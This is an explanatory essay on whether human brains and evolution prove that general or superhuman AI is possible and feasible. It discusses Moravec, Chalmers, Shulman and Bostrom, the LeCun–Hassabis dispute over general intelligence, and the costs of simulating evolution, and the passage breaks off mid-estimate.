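# Human brains and evolution as existence proofs for general and superhuman AI

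## What an existence proof shows

Researchers who expect machines to think as well as people often point to the human brain. It is a physical object that obeys the same laws as everything else, so its intelligence shows that a physical thing can have intelligence of that kind. These researchers add that natural selection produced brains over hundreds of millions of years, with no plan and no understanding of what it was producing. They infer that human engineers, who can plan and calculate, should be able to produce such intelligence too. This inference is called the evolutionary argument.

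Writers have drawn conclusions of very different strength from these two facts. A modest one is that general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains, including new ones, is physically possible. (People disagree about how general human intelligence is.) Others conclude that engineers can build human-level AI, an artificial system that matches people in virtually all cognitive tasks of interest. Still others expect superhuman AI, which exceeds the best people either in one domain, such as chess, or in general. The brain is excellent evidence for some of these conclusions but much weaker evidence for the others.

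### Knowing that, without knowing how

The phrase "existence proof" comes from mathematics. One such proof shows that an irrational number (one that no fraction of whole numbers equals) can give a rational result when raised to an irrational power. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 again gives an example, because the exponents multiply (√2 × √2 = 2) and the result is √2 squared, which is 2. The proof doesn't show which of the two is the example, and mathematicians needed a much deeper theorem to find that out.

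In discussions of AI, an existence proof is an actual case that shows a kind of thing to be possible, whether or not anyone knows how to make another. A pigeon is heavier than air, so anyone who saw one fly in 1850 could be certain that heavier-than-air flight was possible, even with no idea how to build a wing that would lift a person. Moravec (1976) applied this example to AI in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, writing that birds, bats and insects had demonstrated flight before people mastered it, and that animals had likewise demonstrated intelligence.

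### From actual to possible

An existence proof relies on the rule that whatever is actual is possible. This rule follows from axiom T, the principle that if a proposition is necessary, then it is true (□p → p). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* (2007) characterises the objective kinds of necessity by this axiom. Applied to "not p", the axiom implies that if p is necessarily false, then p is false. It follows that if p is true, p is not necessarily false, which is what "possible" means. Inferring from a working brain that such a thing is possible therefore requires no neuroscience or theory of intelligence.

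The rule has a limit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes, knowledge of what is actual is a poor guide to possibilities that nothing has yet realised. An actual case proves only that something fitting the same description is possible. A human brain evolved, consists of living tissue, and spent years among people who talked to it and taught it. It therefore proves that an evolved, living, socially raised intelligence is possible.

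The existence of an evolved, living intelligence proves that intelligence is possible, but not that it is possible without evolution or life. Similarly, red balls alone do not prove that a ball of another colour is possible. We accept that one is because we already know that colour has nothing to do with being round. People disagree about whether intelligence is independent of evolution, life and upbringing in the same way. Anyone who argues that an intelligence could be designed by engineers, or could exist without being alive or being brought up, therefore has to give a reason for thinking that human intelligence did not depend on the missing feature.

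*What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* (George, 2017) calls our brains the one existence proof of artificial general intelligence. George, then a researcher at the AI company Vicarious, acknowledged that brains are no existence proof for an arbitrarily powerful intelligence, which would need infinite computing power or infinite data. Yet he also took the brain's example to guarantee that people will eventually be able to build artificial general intelligence. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible and can evolve, but this doesn't guarantee that engineers will manage to design it. His own commentary supports more caution. He pointed out that evolution took millions of years and many fortuitous events to reach human-like intelligence, and that it worked with proteins and cells that already obeyed the physics of the world in which the organisms had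 to survive.

### Possible, feasible, probable, soon

Someone who asks whether a machine could be as intelligent as a person may be asking any of at least five questions. They may want to know whether such a machine is logically possible (free of contradiction), physically possible (compatible with the laws of nature), feasible (achievable by human engineers with resources they could plausibly have), probable, or coming soon. For each of the first four tests, there are cases that pass it but fail the next.

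Faster-than-light travel is logically possible, because its description contains no contradiction, but physically impossible, because a law of nature rules it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) uses it as an example of this distinction. George's machine with infinite computing power is in the same category, since it is easy to imagine but impossible to build.

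Replaying the evolution of nervous systems in a computer is physically possible, but doing it straightforwardly is not feasible. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) estimates that completing such a simulation in a year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 arithmetic operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The most powerful supercomputer at the time managed 10^16. Shulman and Bostrom judged that even a century of growth in computing power at the customary rate would not close the gap, though they thought clever shortcuts might enormously reduce the computation required. Something can be feasible even if present technology can't do it. For example, nobody can fly from London to New York in under an hour because nobody has built a plane that fast, but that doesn't show that building one is infeasible.

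A project can be feasible and still be unlikely to happen because nobody will pay for it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) estimated that simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would spend more than about a hundred million pounds, or one "millikeynes", a thousandth of what the economist John Maynard Keynes had supposedly been worth to the world. Money is only one such obstacle. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) uses the word "defeaters" for whatever keeps people from exercising a capacity to create intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

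Chalmers also judged human-level AI to be probable but not soon. In 2010 he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at somewhere over one-half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. These two judgements are consistent, even if his timing proves wrong. "Soon" covers different periods in this literature. Moravec had a decade in mind for the necessary computing power, while Chalmers stipulates that his "before long" means within centuries.

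An existence proof shows that something is physically possible, and therefore logically possible, but does not by itself show that people could build it. The Sun shows that a ball of gas can hold itself together by gravity and shine for billions of years, but nobody takes it as a sign that engineers could make one. If brains are better evidence than stars of what engineers could build, the reason must be how brains came about.

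### The chain of claims

Set out in full, the argument that runs from brains to superhuman machines looks like this:

1. Brains are physical and intelligent.
2. Evolution made them without foresight.
3. Engineers can match what evolution did.
4. Another substrate will serve, a substrate being the material that a mind or computation runs on, such as neurons or silicon chips.
5. The human level is not the ceiling.

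Observation supports the claims about brains and their origin. People are plainly intelligent in the ordinary sense, and the brain, like every other organ, appears to be a system of parts that interact in a law-governed way. Chalmers considers one objection, a strong dualism on which something nonphysical helps drive the brain and cannot be copied. He sees little evidence for it but does not regard the matter as entirely closed. Biologists reconstruct evolution from fossils, anatomy and genes, and the evidence that it produced the human brain is overwhelming. But they have observed only one success at the human level, and any observer was bound to find such a success on their own planet. The observation that evolution produced human intelligence therefore doesn't establish that it did so without extraordinary luck, which has to be inferred.

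If brains and evolution are the only evidence, the remaining claims are also inferences, and they need different premises. The claim that engineers can match evolution relies on a comparison between two very different design processes. The claim about substrates depends on which features of neural tissue produce intelligence and which are incidental. Whether intelligence can exceed the human level depends on whether human limits come from the particular constraints on human brains or from the nature of intelligence itself. Working AI systems now provide evidence on these points too, but that evidence is separate from the existence proof.

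"Chain" is a slightly misleading word for this, because some of the claims can be false without undermining the others. A person who believes that only living tissue can support a mind might still expect engineers to grow an artificial brain, and Good allowed that builders might conceivably use DNA. The claim about the ceiling also has two parts. Shulman and Bostrom remarked in 2012 that software was already superhuman in many fields, so superhuman ability in single domains had been observed by then, while general superhuman ability remained an inference. None of the claims on the list concerns how likely such AI is or how soon it might arrive, so a forecast needs further premises about money, motives and the pace of research.

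### What people have used the argument for

Good treated the brain more as a model to copy than as a proof of anything. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, and he took it for granted that people could build one. He expected the first such machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, work in parallel as the brain does, and learn from reinforcement much as a child does. Evolution plays almost no part in the paper. Good also didn't rely on the brain to argue that machines could get past the human level. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier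 to make human brains by having children. Good answered that if such a machine could exist, one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent. Nobody built an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, though Good had thought it more likely than not that somebody would.

Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford, argued from evolution that intelligence might be easier to construct than people assumed, because it had appeared independently in vertebrates and in molluscs such as the octopus. AI research was nevertheless going badly in 1976, which he attributed to a shortage of computing power. He estimated that the human visual system carries out the equivalent of 10,000 simple operations every second, each over a whole million-pixel image. The PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times too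 slow. He reduced this figure to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. Other comparisons led him to a general figure of about a million, a gap he thought electronics could close in a decade. He argued that "with enough power anything will fly", comparing AI to early aircraft, which had also struggled for lack of power.

Within three weeks, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had written a reply, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (McCarthy, 1976). He shared the general optimism but rejected Moravec's diagnosis. He saw no guarantee that the ideas then current in AI would be enough even with a billion times the computing power. He also argued that if only speed were missing, a slow machine should still get the right answer eventually. On Moravec's own figures, fully processing one picture would take 160,000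 seconds, a little under two days, and a newer model of the computer could do it in about nine hours. A brute-force solution to vision should therefore have been demonstrable already. McCarthy's argument does not challenge the existence proof, but it undermines the conclusion Moravec drew from it, because knowing that brains are intelligent does not tell a researcher what machines lack.

*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec 1978), a revised version of the essay, stated the premise that the argument depends on. Moravec wrote that if a device is too hard for our technology to build, we should not expect to find it in the biological world. Conversely, if something has evolved, designing its equal is "not an impossibly difficult task". These are the same claim stated in two directions, so neither supports the other, and the argument still depends on whether engineers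 can do whatever evolution can. McCarthy's remark that some possible designs could not evolve does not settle this, because evolution might still produce things that engineers cannot design. Moravec also became more cautious about timing. In 1976 he expected people to match evolution's achievement "in short order", but in 1978 he wrote of a time span like that of other technological accomplishments.

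Flight is the most favourable case for this premise. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, describes a sceptic of aviation who objects that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, and asks why engineers should be any faster. Engineers did develop aircraft far faster than evolution produced birds. One success doesn't establish how often engineers can outpace evolution, but it does show that the length of evolution's search is a bad measure of how long engineers will need.

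Chalmers used the evolutionary argument as one part of his analysis of Good's intelligence explosion, which cannot start until there is AI of at least human level. Evolution's success was one of his two main reasons for expecting such AI. The other was that people might one day simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He thought the evolutionary argument made at least a prima facie case, but he listed possible objections, including that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck.

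Shulman and Bostrom examined how the argument from evolution fares if human intelligence arose by luck. They quoted both Moravec and Chalmers as proponents and separated two arguments that had been made together. The first takes evolution's success as a sign that the problem is not too hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. The second holds that engineers could solve it by running an evolutionary process on fast enough computers. Both assume that human intelligence was not hard to evolve. The fact that it evolved here is weak evidence for that, because every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, however rarely evolution produces intelligence. They found that how much this weakens the arguments depends on unsettled questions about how to reason from one's own existence. Even on the less favourable answers, they concluded, the details of the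 evolutionary record should raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

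## Whether human brains are generally intelligent

Human brains are an existence proof for general intelligence only if human intelligence is general, and some prominent AI researchers deny that it is. Much of the disagreement arises because "general" has at least three meanings in this debate.

### Three meanings of "general"

The least demanding meaning of "general" is human breadth, the ability to handle about as wide a range of tasks as a typical person. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, collect several definitions of this kind, including one that requires a machine to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They point out that people often confuse two kinds of breadth. One is the range of things a single educated adult can do, such as plan, move about, use tools and think abstractly.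 The other is people's ability to specialise in almost any occupation, from medicine to plumbing, although nobody masters all of them.

Definitions of human breadth also differ on whether to count what a person can already do or what a person could learn. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues for measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns skills that are new to it, because enough built-in knowledge or training data can produce any level of skill at a single task. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them, while Chollet's may be so narrow that it measures aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

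A second meaning, which can be called Turing generality, is the ability to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Something is computable if a step-by-step procedure can produce it. The name comes from the Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, which has unlimited memory and can carry out any such procedure. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could do the same by hand. A system qualifies even if it would need longer than the age of the universe to learn a task.

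The most demanding meaning is good performance across all computable environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned this idea into a formula. They picture an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed repeatedly and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning both coins if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter then add up the agent's results over every environment that a computer program could describe:

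Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π, and V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in environment μ, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Legg and Hutter justify this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but people would not consider 58 the intelligent answer.

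Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it exactly. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the formula is a theoretical definition and unsuitable for testing real agents directly. Nobody therefore knows what a person would score, except that it would be lower than AIXI's score.

### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

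In December 2025, Yann LeCun and DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*, he called human generality an illusion and gave chess as an example. He said people are bad at chess compared with machines because they lack the memory to search many possible sequences of moves.

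Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning. But he argued that brains are "extremely general", because they are approximate Turing machines and could in theory learn anything computable. He found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

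Goldfeder, LeCun and their co-authors replied in a paper that appeared in February 2026. They deny confusing the two terms, since they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They consider it far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines. Even if that were true, they argue, real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so brains can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They think people feel general because people cannot perceive their own blind spots.

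Both sides can be right, because LeCun is talking about what a brain can do with the resources it has and Hassabis about what it could do with unlimited resources. But Turing generality is too easy to achieve to settle much, since an ordinary desktop computer with unlimited memory would also count as a Turing machine. Unlimited data makes learning easy too. Chollet points out that a simple lookup table, which matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored, could "solve" any video game if it had enough examples. Nobody would call such a table intelligent. Hassabis's remark about chess and aircraft supports his position better, because it concerns what people have done with limited brains.

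LeCun's chess example is weaker than it looks because it concerns how well people perform, not how many things they can do. Someone who was mediocre at every task would still be generally intelligent. Computers can beat the world champion, so humans don't play chess as well as possible, but they could still be capable of a very wide range of tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace artificial general intelligence as its goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills, but they leave open which tasks count as useful. Although the name avoids the word "general", the goal requires more breadth than humans have, so human brains are not an existence proof for it.

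### Counting functions

LeCun had supported his view with a mathematical argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun: Benchmarks for Human-Level Intelligence*. The argument starts from the number of different yes-or-no questions one could ask about the same input.

Suppose the input is two signals, each on or off, so there are four possible patterns. A yes-or-no function gives one of two answers for each pattern, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 such functions. With n signals, there are 2^n patterns and therefore 2^(2^n) functions.

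Suppose that 10^15 bits are enough to describe everything about a brain that affects its answers. That would allow ten bits for each of 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons. There are 2^(10^15) possible descriptions of this length, and each fixes at most one function of the input, so all possible brains of this size can together compute at most that many functions. With 50 input signals there are 2^50 patterns, or about 1.13 × 10^15, and so about 2^(1.13 × 10^15) functions. The brains could therefore compute at most about one in 10^(38 trillion) of these functions.

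The result hardly depends on the estimate of the brain's size. If describing a brain took a thousand times as many bits, the number of functions would exceed the number of possible brains at 60 signals instead of 50. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres, which LeCun treats as a million on-off signals. These signals can form 2^1,000,000 patterns, so the number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000). The interview transcript mistakenly gives the number of patterns as the number of functions, and the correct figure strengthens the argument.

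This argument proves that no finite system, including the brain, is general if "general" means able to compute every function of its inputs. Even a computer with one bit of memory for each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could not store an arbitrary function of 266 binary signals. So the argument does not show that brains are specialised in a way that some better machine could avoid. It also does not refute Hassabis, since Turing generality allows the memory to grow with the task.

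The fraction of all functions that people can learn also tells us very little about how broad their abilities are. Nearly all of those functions are patternless lists of answers, with no rule shorter than the list itself. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound showing that at most one string of bits in 512 can be compressed by ten or more bits. The problems that people care about do have patterns. For example, "Are more than half of these million signals on?" has a full list of answers with 2^1,000,000 entries, yet a child can understand the rule from one sentence. The fraction would be indistinguishable from zero both for a thermostat and for a system that could learn every useful rule anyone has ever thought of, so it is useless as a measure of breadth.

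LeCun replies that people can only list the kinds of structure they are able to notice. His example is a gas, which physicists describe by a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, treating the remaining detail of how the molecules move as heat. He thinks it very possible that this motion has strong structure that people are not wired to perceive. This is a fair warning against judging human breadth by a list of tasks that humans drew up. But it is only a possibility, and people have often used instruments and mathematics to discover structure that their senses don't register, such as radio waves, so a limit on perception need not limit understanding.

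### No free lunch

Critics of general intelligence also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which mathematicians proved in the 1990s. One of these, David Wolpert's theorem about learning from examples, shows that every learner's accuracy on examples it has not seen averages 50% across all possible yes-or-no problems.

The case of two signals shows why. Suppose a learner has seen the right answers for three of the four patterns and must guess the fourth. Whichever three answers it saw, two of the 16 functions fit them. One gives "yes" for the fourth pattern and the other gives "no", so any guess, however the learner makes it, is right for one function and wrong for the other. With more signals, the functions that fit the data still split evenly on every unseen pattern. A related theorem holds that every learner does badly on some task that another learner does perfectly.

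Goldfeder and colleagues use these theorems to argue that a machine able to do anything computable is not feasible. That is correct for a machine with finite resources, as the counting argument shows. But the theorems don't rule out a learner that does well on the problems that actually arise, because the 50% average gives every function the same weight. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call equal weighting absurd for real situations, since the world is full of structure that a learner can exploit. Legg and Hutter's measure instead gives simple environments more weight, so some agents do score higher than others. A perfect score is unattainable because of the computation that AIXI would need.

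Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real problems have structure in common. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged them into images, and gave them to a type of neural network designed for computer vision. The tables had no spatial structure, yet the networks fitted the correct answers more readily than random ones, and the researchers proved bounds showing that much of what the networks learned would carry over to new cases. They attribute this to a bias toward simple patterns in both the networks and the data. They also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probability to simpler number sequences, as did untrained language models with random settings. A single learner can therefore do well in domains it wasn't designed for.

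Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a specialist should outperform a generalist, because a system that divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks has a share for each that shrinks towards zero. They cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would match it. It is plausible that a specialist will be best at a given task. But as an argument against breadth, this assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others, and they acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. For example, a person who learns to read can use that skill to study many subjects.

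### Assumptions that suit this world

If no learner can succeed without favouring some patterns over others, the human brain must favour some too. Researchers call such a preference an inductive bias, meaning an assumption that a learner has before it sees any data and that shapes how it generalises. George explains human versatility by suggesting that tasks which look very different have underlying similarities, and that evolution found, by trial and error, a set of assumptions that work well for learning in this world. These assumptions have to be specific enough to make learning fast and general enough to keep the learner versatile.

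One such assumption, built into the wiring of the visual cortex, is that nearby points in a scene usually belong together. LeCun's interview illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random order, which then stays fixed. All the information still reaches the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene now arrive far apart. LeCun predicts that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours.

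LeCun takes this as proof of specialisation, and in a sense it is. But neighbouring points are related in nearly every scene on Earth, so the assumption hardly limits people in practice. An assumption can also be useful outside the domain it came from. The vision networks that Goldblum and colleagues used have similar local wiring, yet they learned from tables whose neighbouring entries were unrelated.

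Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so a researcher who tested people in many sports would find a common factor behind their results. Psychologists have found such a factor behind scores on different mental tests and call it *g*, for general intelligence. But the common factor in sport doesn't show that the human body suits every environment, since even a very fit person can't survive on Venus or in the atmosphere of Jupiter. Similarly, *g* doesn't show that human intelligence suits every problem, since psychologists' tests only include tasks that people can do.

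The comparison between bodies and minds also supports the view that human intelligence is general. Human bodies evolved largely for life on the African savanna, yet people climb Mount Everest, play basketball and skydive. Chollet concludes that human bodies and minds are both general in a limited sense, able to do many things beyond the tasks that shaped them but not every possible task. This fits the evidence better than LeCun's claim that human generality is an illusion, because people learned to prove theorems and design aircraft even though natural selection did not favour anyone for doing either.

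### Replacing "general" with "as broad as a human"

The existence proof does not depend on the disputed word "general". It requires only a description that people satisfy and that would matter if a machine satisfied it, such as "able to learn medicine, plumbing, algebra and chess, among thousands of other things". It was not obvious in advance that one kind of physical object could satisfy this description. If "general" means "as broad as a human", people are generally intelligent by definition. Goldfeder and colleagues object that this is circular, because it defines generality in human terms and then holds up humanity as the model of it. That would be a good objection to an attempt to prove that people are general in some absolute sense, which the existence proof does not require.

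A physical system, then, can have abilities as broad as a human's. This is enough for human-level AI, which only has to match people. AI that exceeded the best people at every task people can do would not need universal intelligence either, so LeCun's arguments don't rule it out. The goal that he and his co-authors propose assumes that something close to such AI is possible.

Human brains do not support the stronger conclusion that a machine could do well in every computable environment. They also don't show that a learner could start with no assumptions and still learn as quickly as a child, because evolution supplied brains with assumptions. Engineers who want human breadth will have to build in suitable assumptions or find a process that produces them. George expects that evolving intelligence in a computer without such assumptions would be significantly harder than biological evolution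 was, because the materials that evolution worked with already carried information about the world.

Chollet observes that if people had universal intelligence, the brain would contain a universal method, and copying it might be the shortest route to AI. If human intelligence is instead broad but fitted to human problems, there may be no such method to find.

In a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that human brains may instead owe their breadth to a very large set of mental tools that can be connected in many ways, which eventually allowed people to copy each other's behaviour and so accumulate culture. He compares this to single-celled organisms, some of which can live in many environments because they make far more enzymes than any one environment requires. Making the surplus takes resources, but it lets evolution find new combinations by blind search.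 He gives a similar result for a toy problem with logic gates, the simple switches that make up a computer. A network of sixteen gates has enough spare capacity for random search to find new functions easily, but a network of four does not.

Hanson points out that people often recover abilities after brain damage, as one would expect if other combinations of tools could do the same job. But a single learning method spread throughout the brain would also explain these recoveries, so they favor neither account. If Hanson is right that the brain relies on many tools, it still proves that human-level breadth of ability is possible, but engineers would have to assemble a large collection of tools rather than discover a single method.

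## What evolution's success says about the difficulty of building intelligence

Natural selection has already produced what engineers need, whether that is a single learning method or a large collection of mental tools. Chalmers stated the evolutionary argument as a set of premises, which makes it easier to see where a critic can object.

### The argument premise by premise

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average person. He argues as follows:

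1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Nearly all the controversy is about the second premise. Chalmers supports it by arguing that people, unlike evolution, can plan, so they should in principle reach the same result much faster.

He then lists ways to resist the argument. A critic could deny that evolution produced intelligence, or accept that it did but hold that people cannot mechanically replicate the process. Evolution might have needed help from a superintelligent being or some other non-mechanical process, an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate.

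In response, Chalmers adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. The first is now that evolution produced human-level intelligence in that way, and the second is that if it did, we can produce AI before long. People who believe that God guided evolution could have accepted the original first premise and rejected the second, but now they must reject the first. The same is true of people who think evolution needed extraordinary luck, which Chalmers counts as a kind of miracle.

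The change makes the disagreement clearer but does not make the conclusion more certain. The original first premise was a well-supported biological claim, whereas the new one also implies that evolution needed no extraordinary luck, which biologists have not established.

One objection on the list still applies after the rewording, because a history can be entirely mechanical yet too long and intricate to repeat. Someone who thinks human intelligence depended on a particular sequence of climates, predators and body plans can accept the new first premise and still reject the second. Engineers don't need to follow evolution's route if a shorter one exists, but the premises don't guarantee that one does.

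Chalmers acknowledged that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, and quoted the computer scientist Alan Perlis's joke that a year in artificial intelligence is enough to make one believe in God. Chalmers doubted that programmers would succeed by writing an AI's program directly, but he thought that simulating a brain, evolving programs in a computer and machine learning were all realistic possibilities.

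### Two versions with a shared foundation

The two versions of the argument that Shulman and Bostrom distinguish differ over whether engineers would imitate evolution, but both start from these premises:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If evolution produced human intelligence, then it is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce it.

"Not hard" means, roughly, that evolution can get there by a series of small improvements and does so fairly reliably on planets with life.

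The argument from problem difficulty adds two premises about engineers:

- If human intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce, then human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce.
- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce, they will probably produce it before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will produce human-level AI by some method before too long. Shulman and Bostrom interpret this as the claim that algorithms that would give human-level intelligence on affordable hardware are not too difficult to find.

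The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces the premises about engineers with one about computers:

- Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as occurred in our evolutionary past.

One argument from evolution's success is that engineers will be able to evolve human-level AI inside a computer. They would use a genetic algorithm, a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats this over many generations.

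If human intelligence turned out to be an extraordinary fluke, both versions of the argument would be weaker. The version about computers would also require far more computation, since engineers might have to simulate vast numbers of planets to produce intelligence once.

The versions are also connected through the resources needed to repeat evolution. Engineers with enough resources could match evolution's results even if they never understood them. If repeating evolution takes more than they have, they need better methods, and the argument then depends on how good they are at finding them.

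### Advantages of engineers over evolution

Engineers can look ahead, but natural selection generally cannot favour a worse design today for the sake of a better one in a million years. In the vertebrate eye, for example, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina, which gives each human eye a blind spot. An octopus's eye has no blind spot because the fibres run behind those cells. The vertebrate arrangement is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it even though a better design exists. An engineer who notices the problem can discard the design and start again.

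Engineers can also aim at intelligence directly, whereas natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving offspring. Shulman and Bostrom point out that greater intelligence often has drawbacks, such as higher energy consumption and slower maturation. In a very dangerous environment, most animals die before they can benefit much from what they learn. Much selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as defences against parasites that were themselves evolving. An engineer evolving programs could reward problem-solving alone and make the tests harder in small steps.

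Engineers can also skip much of evolution's work. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that cells use to store and release energy. Shulman and Bostrom think this kind of molecular evolution may have accounted for a large part of all the selection in Earth's history.

These advantages shrink when engineers don't understand what they are building. To look ahead, they have to know which intermediate designs will lead to better ones. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, observed that researchers typically don't know why one neural network design is more accurate than another, which suggests that their own search involved a lot of trial and error. To aim at intelligence, engineers also need a good test of it. As Chollet warned, a system can do well on a test because of its training data and still be poor at learning anything new. Natural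 selection was less prone to this error, because an animal that only appeared to be good at finding food would starve.

Shulman and Bostrom raise a more basic problem. The premise that engineers can do what evolution did assumes some optimism about engineers, which the evolutionary argument cannot itself justify. But too much optimism makes the argument superfluous. Someone who expects AI researchers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind evolution does not need to know that evolution produced intelligence.

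The argument is therefore most useful to people with moderate confidence in engineers. Suppose someone thinks engineers usually solve problems of ordinary difficulty but fears that intelligence is far harder. If evolution produced intelligence without much luck, this fear is less reasonable, because a blind process of small improvements was enough. This person still needs some evidence that engineers can usually do what evolution has done.

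### How well engineers have matched nature

Flight remains the clearest success. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and within about fifty years aircraft could fly faster than sound, which no bird can do. Engineers understood lift well enough to separate it from propulsion, so they used fixed wings and a propeller instead of copying feathers and flapping.

People have matched nature less closely in making fertiliser. Plants need nitrogen, but most of them can't use the nitrogen in air because a very strong bond holds its atoms together in pairs. Bacteria in the roots of beans and clover break this bond at soil temperature and ordinary pressure. The industrial method, which Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed before the First World War, needs more than 400 °C and usually well over a hundred times atmospheric pressure. Chemists have studied the bacterial enzyme for decades, but no process that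 works at soil temperature has displaced the Haber–Bosch method. Even so, factories make enormous quantities of ammonia, and the resulting fertiliser helps feed billions of people.

Engineers have fallen furthest behind evolution in self-repair. A broken bone heals within weeks, and a human liver can grow back after a surgeon removes more than half of it. Materials scientists have made concrete and plastics that seal their own small cracks, but nobody has built a car that can regrow a missing part.

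Whether engineers have matched nature depends on how much of the natural feat they are expected to reproduce. They surpassed birds long ago at moving through the air, but no aircraft can also find its own fuel, repair itself and reproduce, as a bird can. Similarly, engineers can convert huge amounts of nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use, but they need much higher temperatures and pressures than bacteria do.

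The definition of human-level AI concerns only what a system can do, which favours the evolutionary argument. A machine that matched people in virtually all cognitive tasks would qualify even if it needed its own power station and a team of technicians to repair it. Chalmers likewise stipulates that, for his argument, intelligence depends only on behaviour.

But three examples don't establish a success rate, and people remember flight partly because it worked. The examples also differ in how much they depend on living material. Lift depends on the shape and motion of a wing, so it works with aluminium as well as with feathers. Healing depends on living cells throughout the body that can divide and build new tissue. Engineers have good prospects of reproducing intelligence if it is like lift, but they may find it much harder if intelligence depends on living cells in the way that healing does.

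### The cost of repeating evolution

If engineers could repeat evolution in a computer, they would not need to know what intelligence depends on. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power this would take by counting only the activity of nervous systems, assuming that engineers can skip most of the evolution that came before nervous systems.

Shulman and Bostrom began their count of the world's neurons with insects, which are numerous enough to dominate the total. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This estimate is deliberately high, since most smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. They then multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture all human brains together contained fewer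 than 10^18 neurons.

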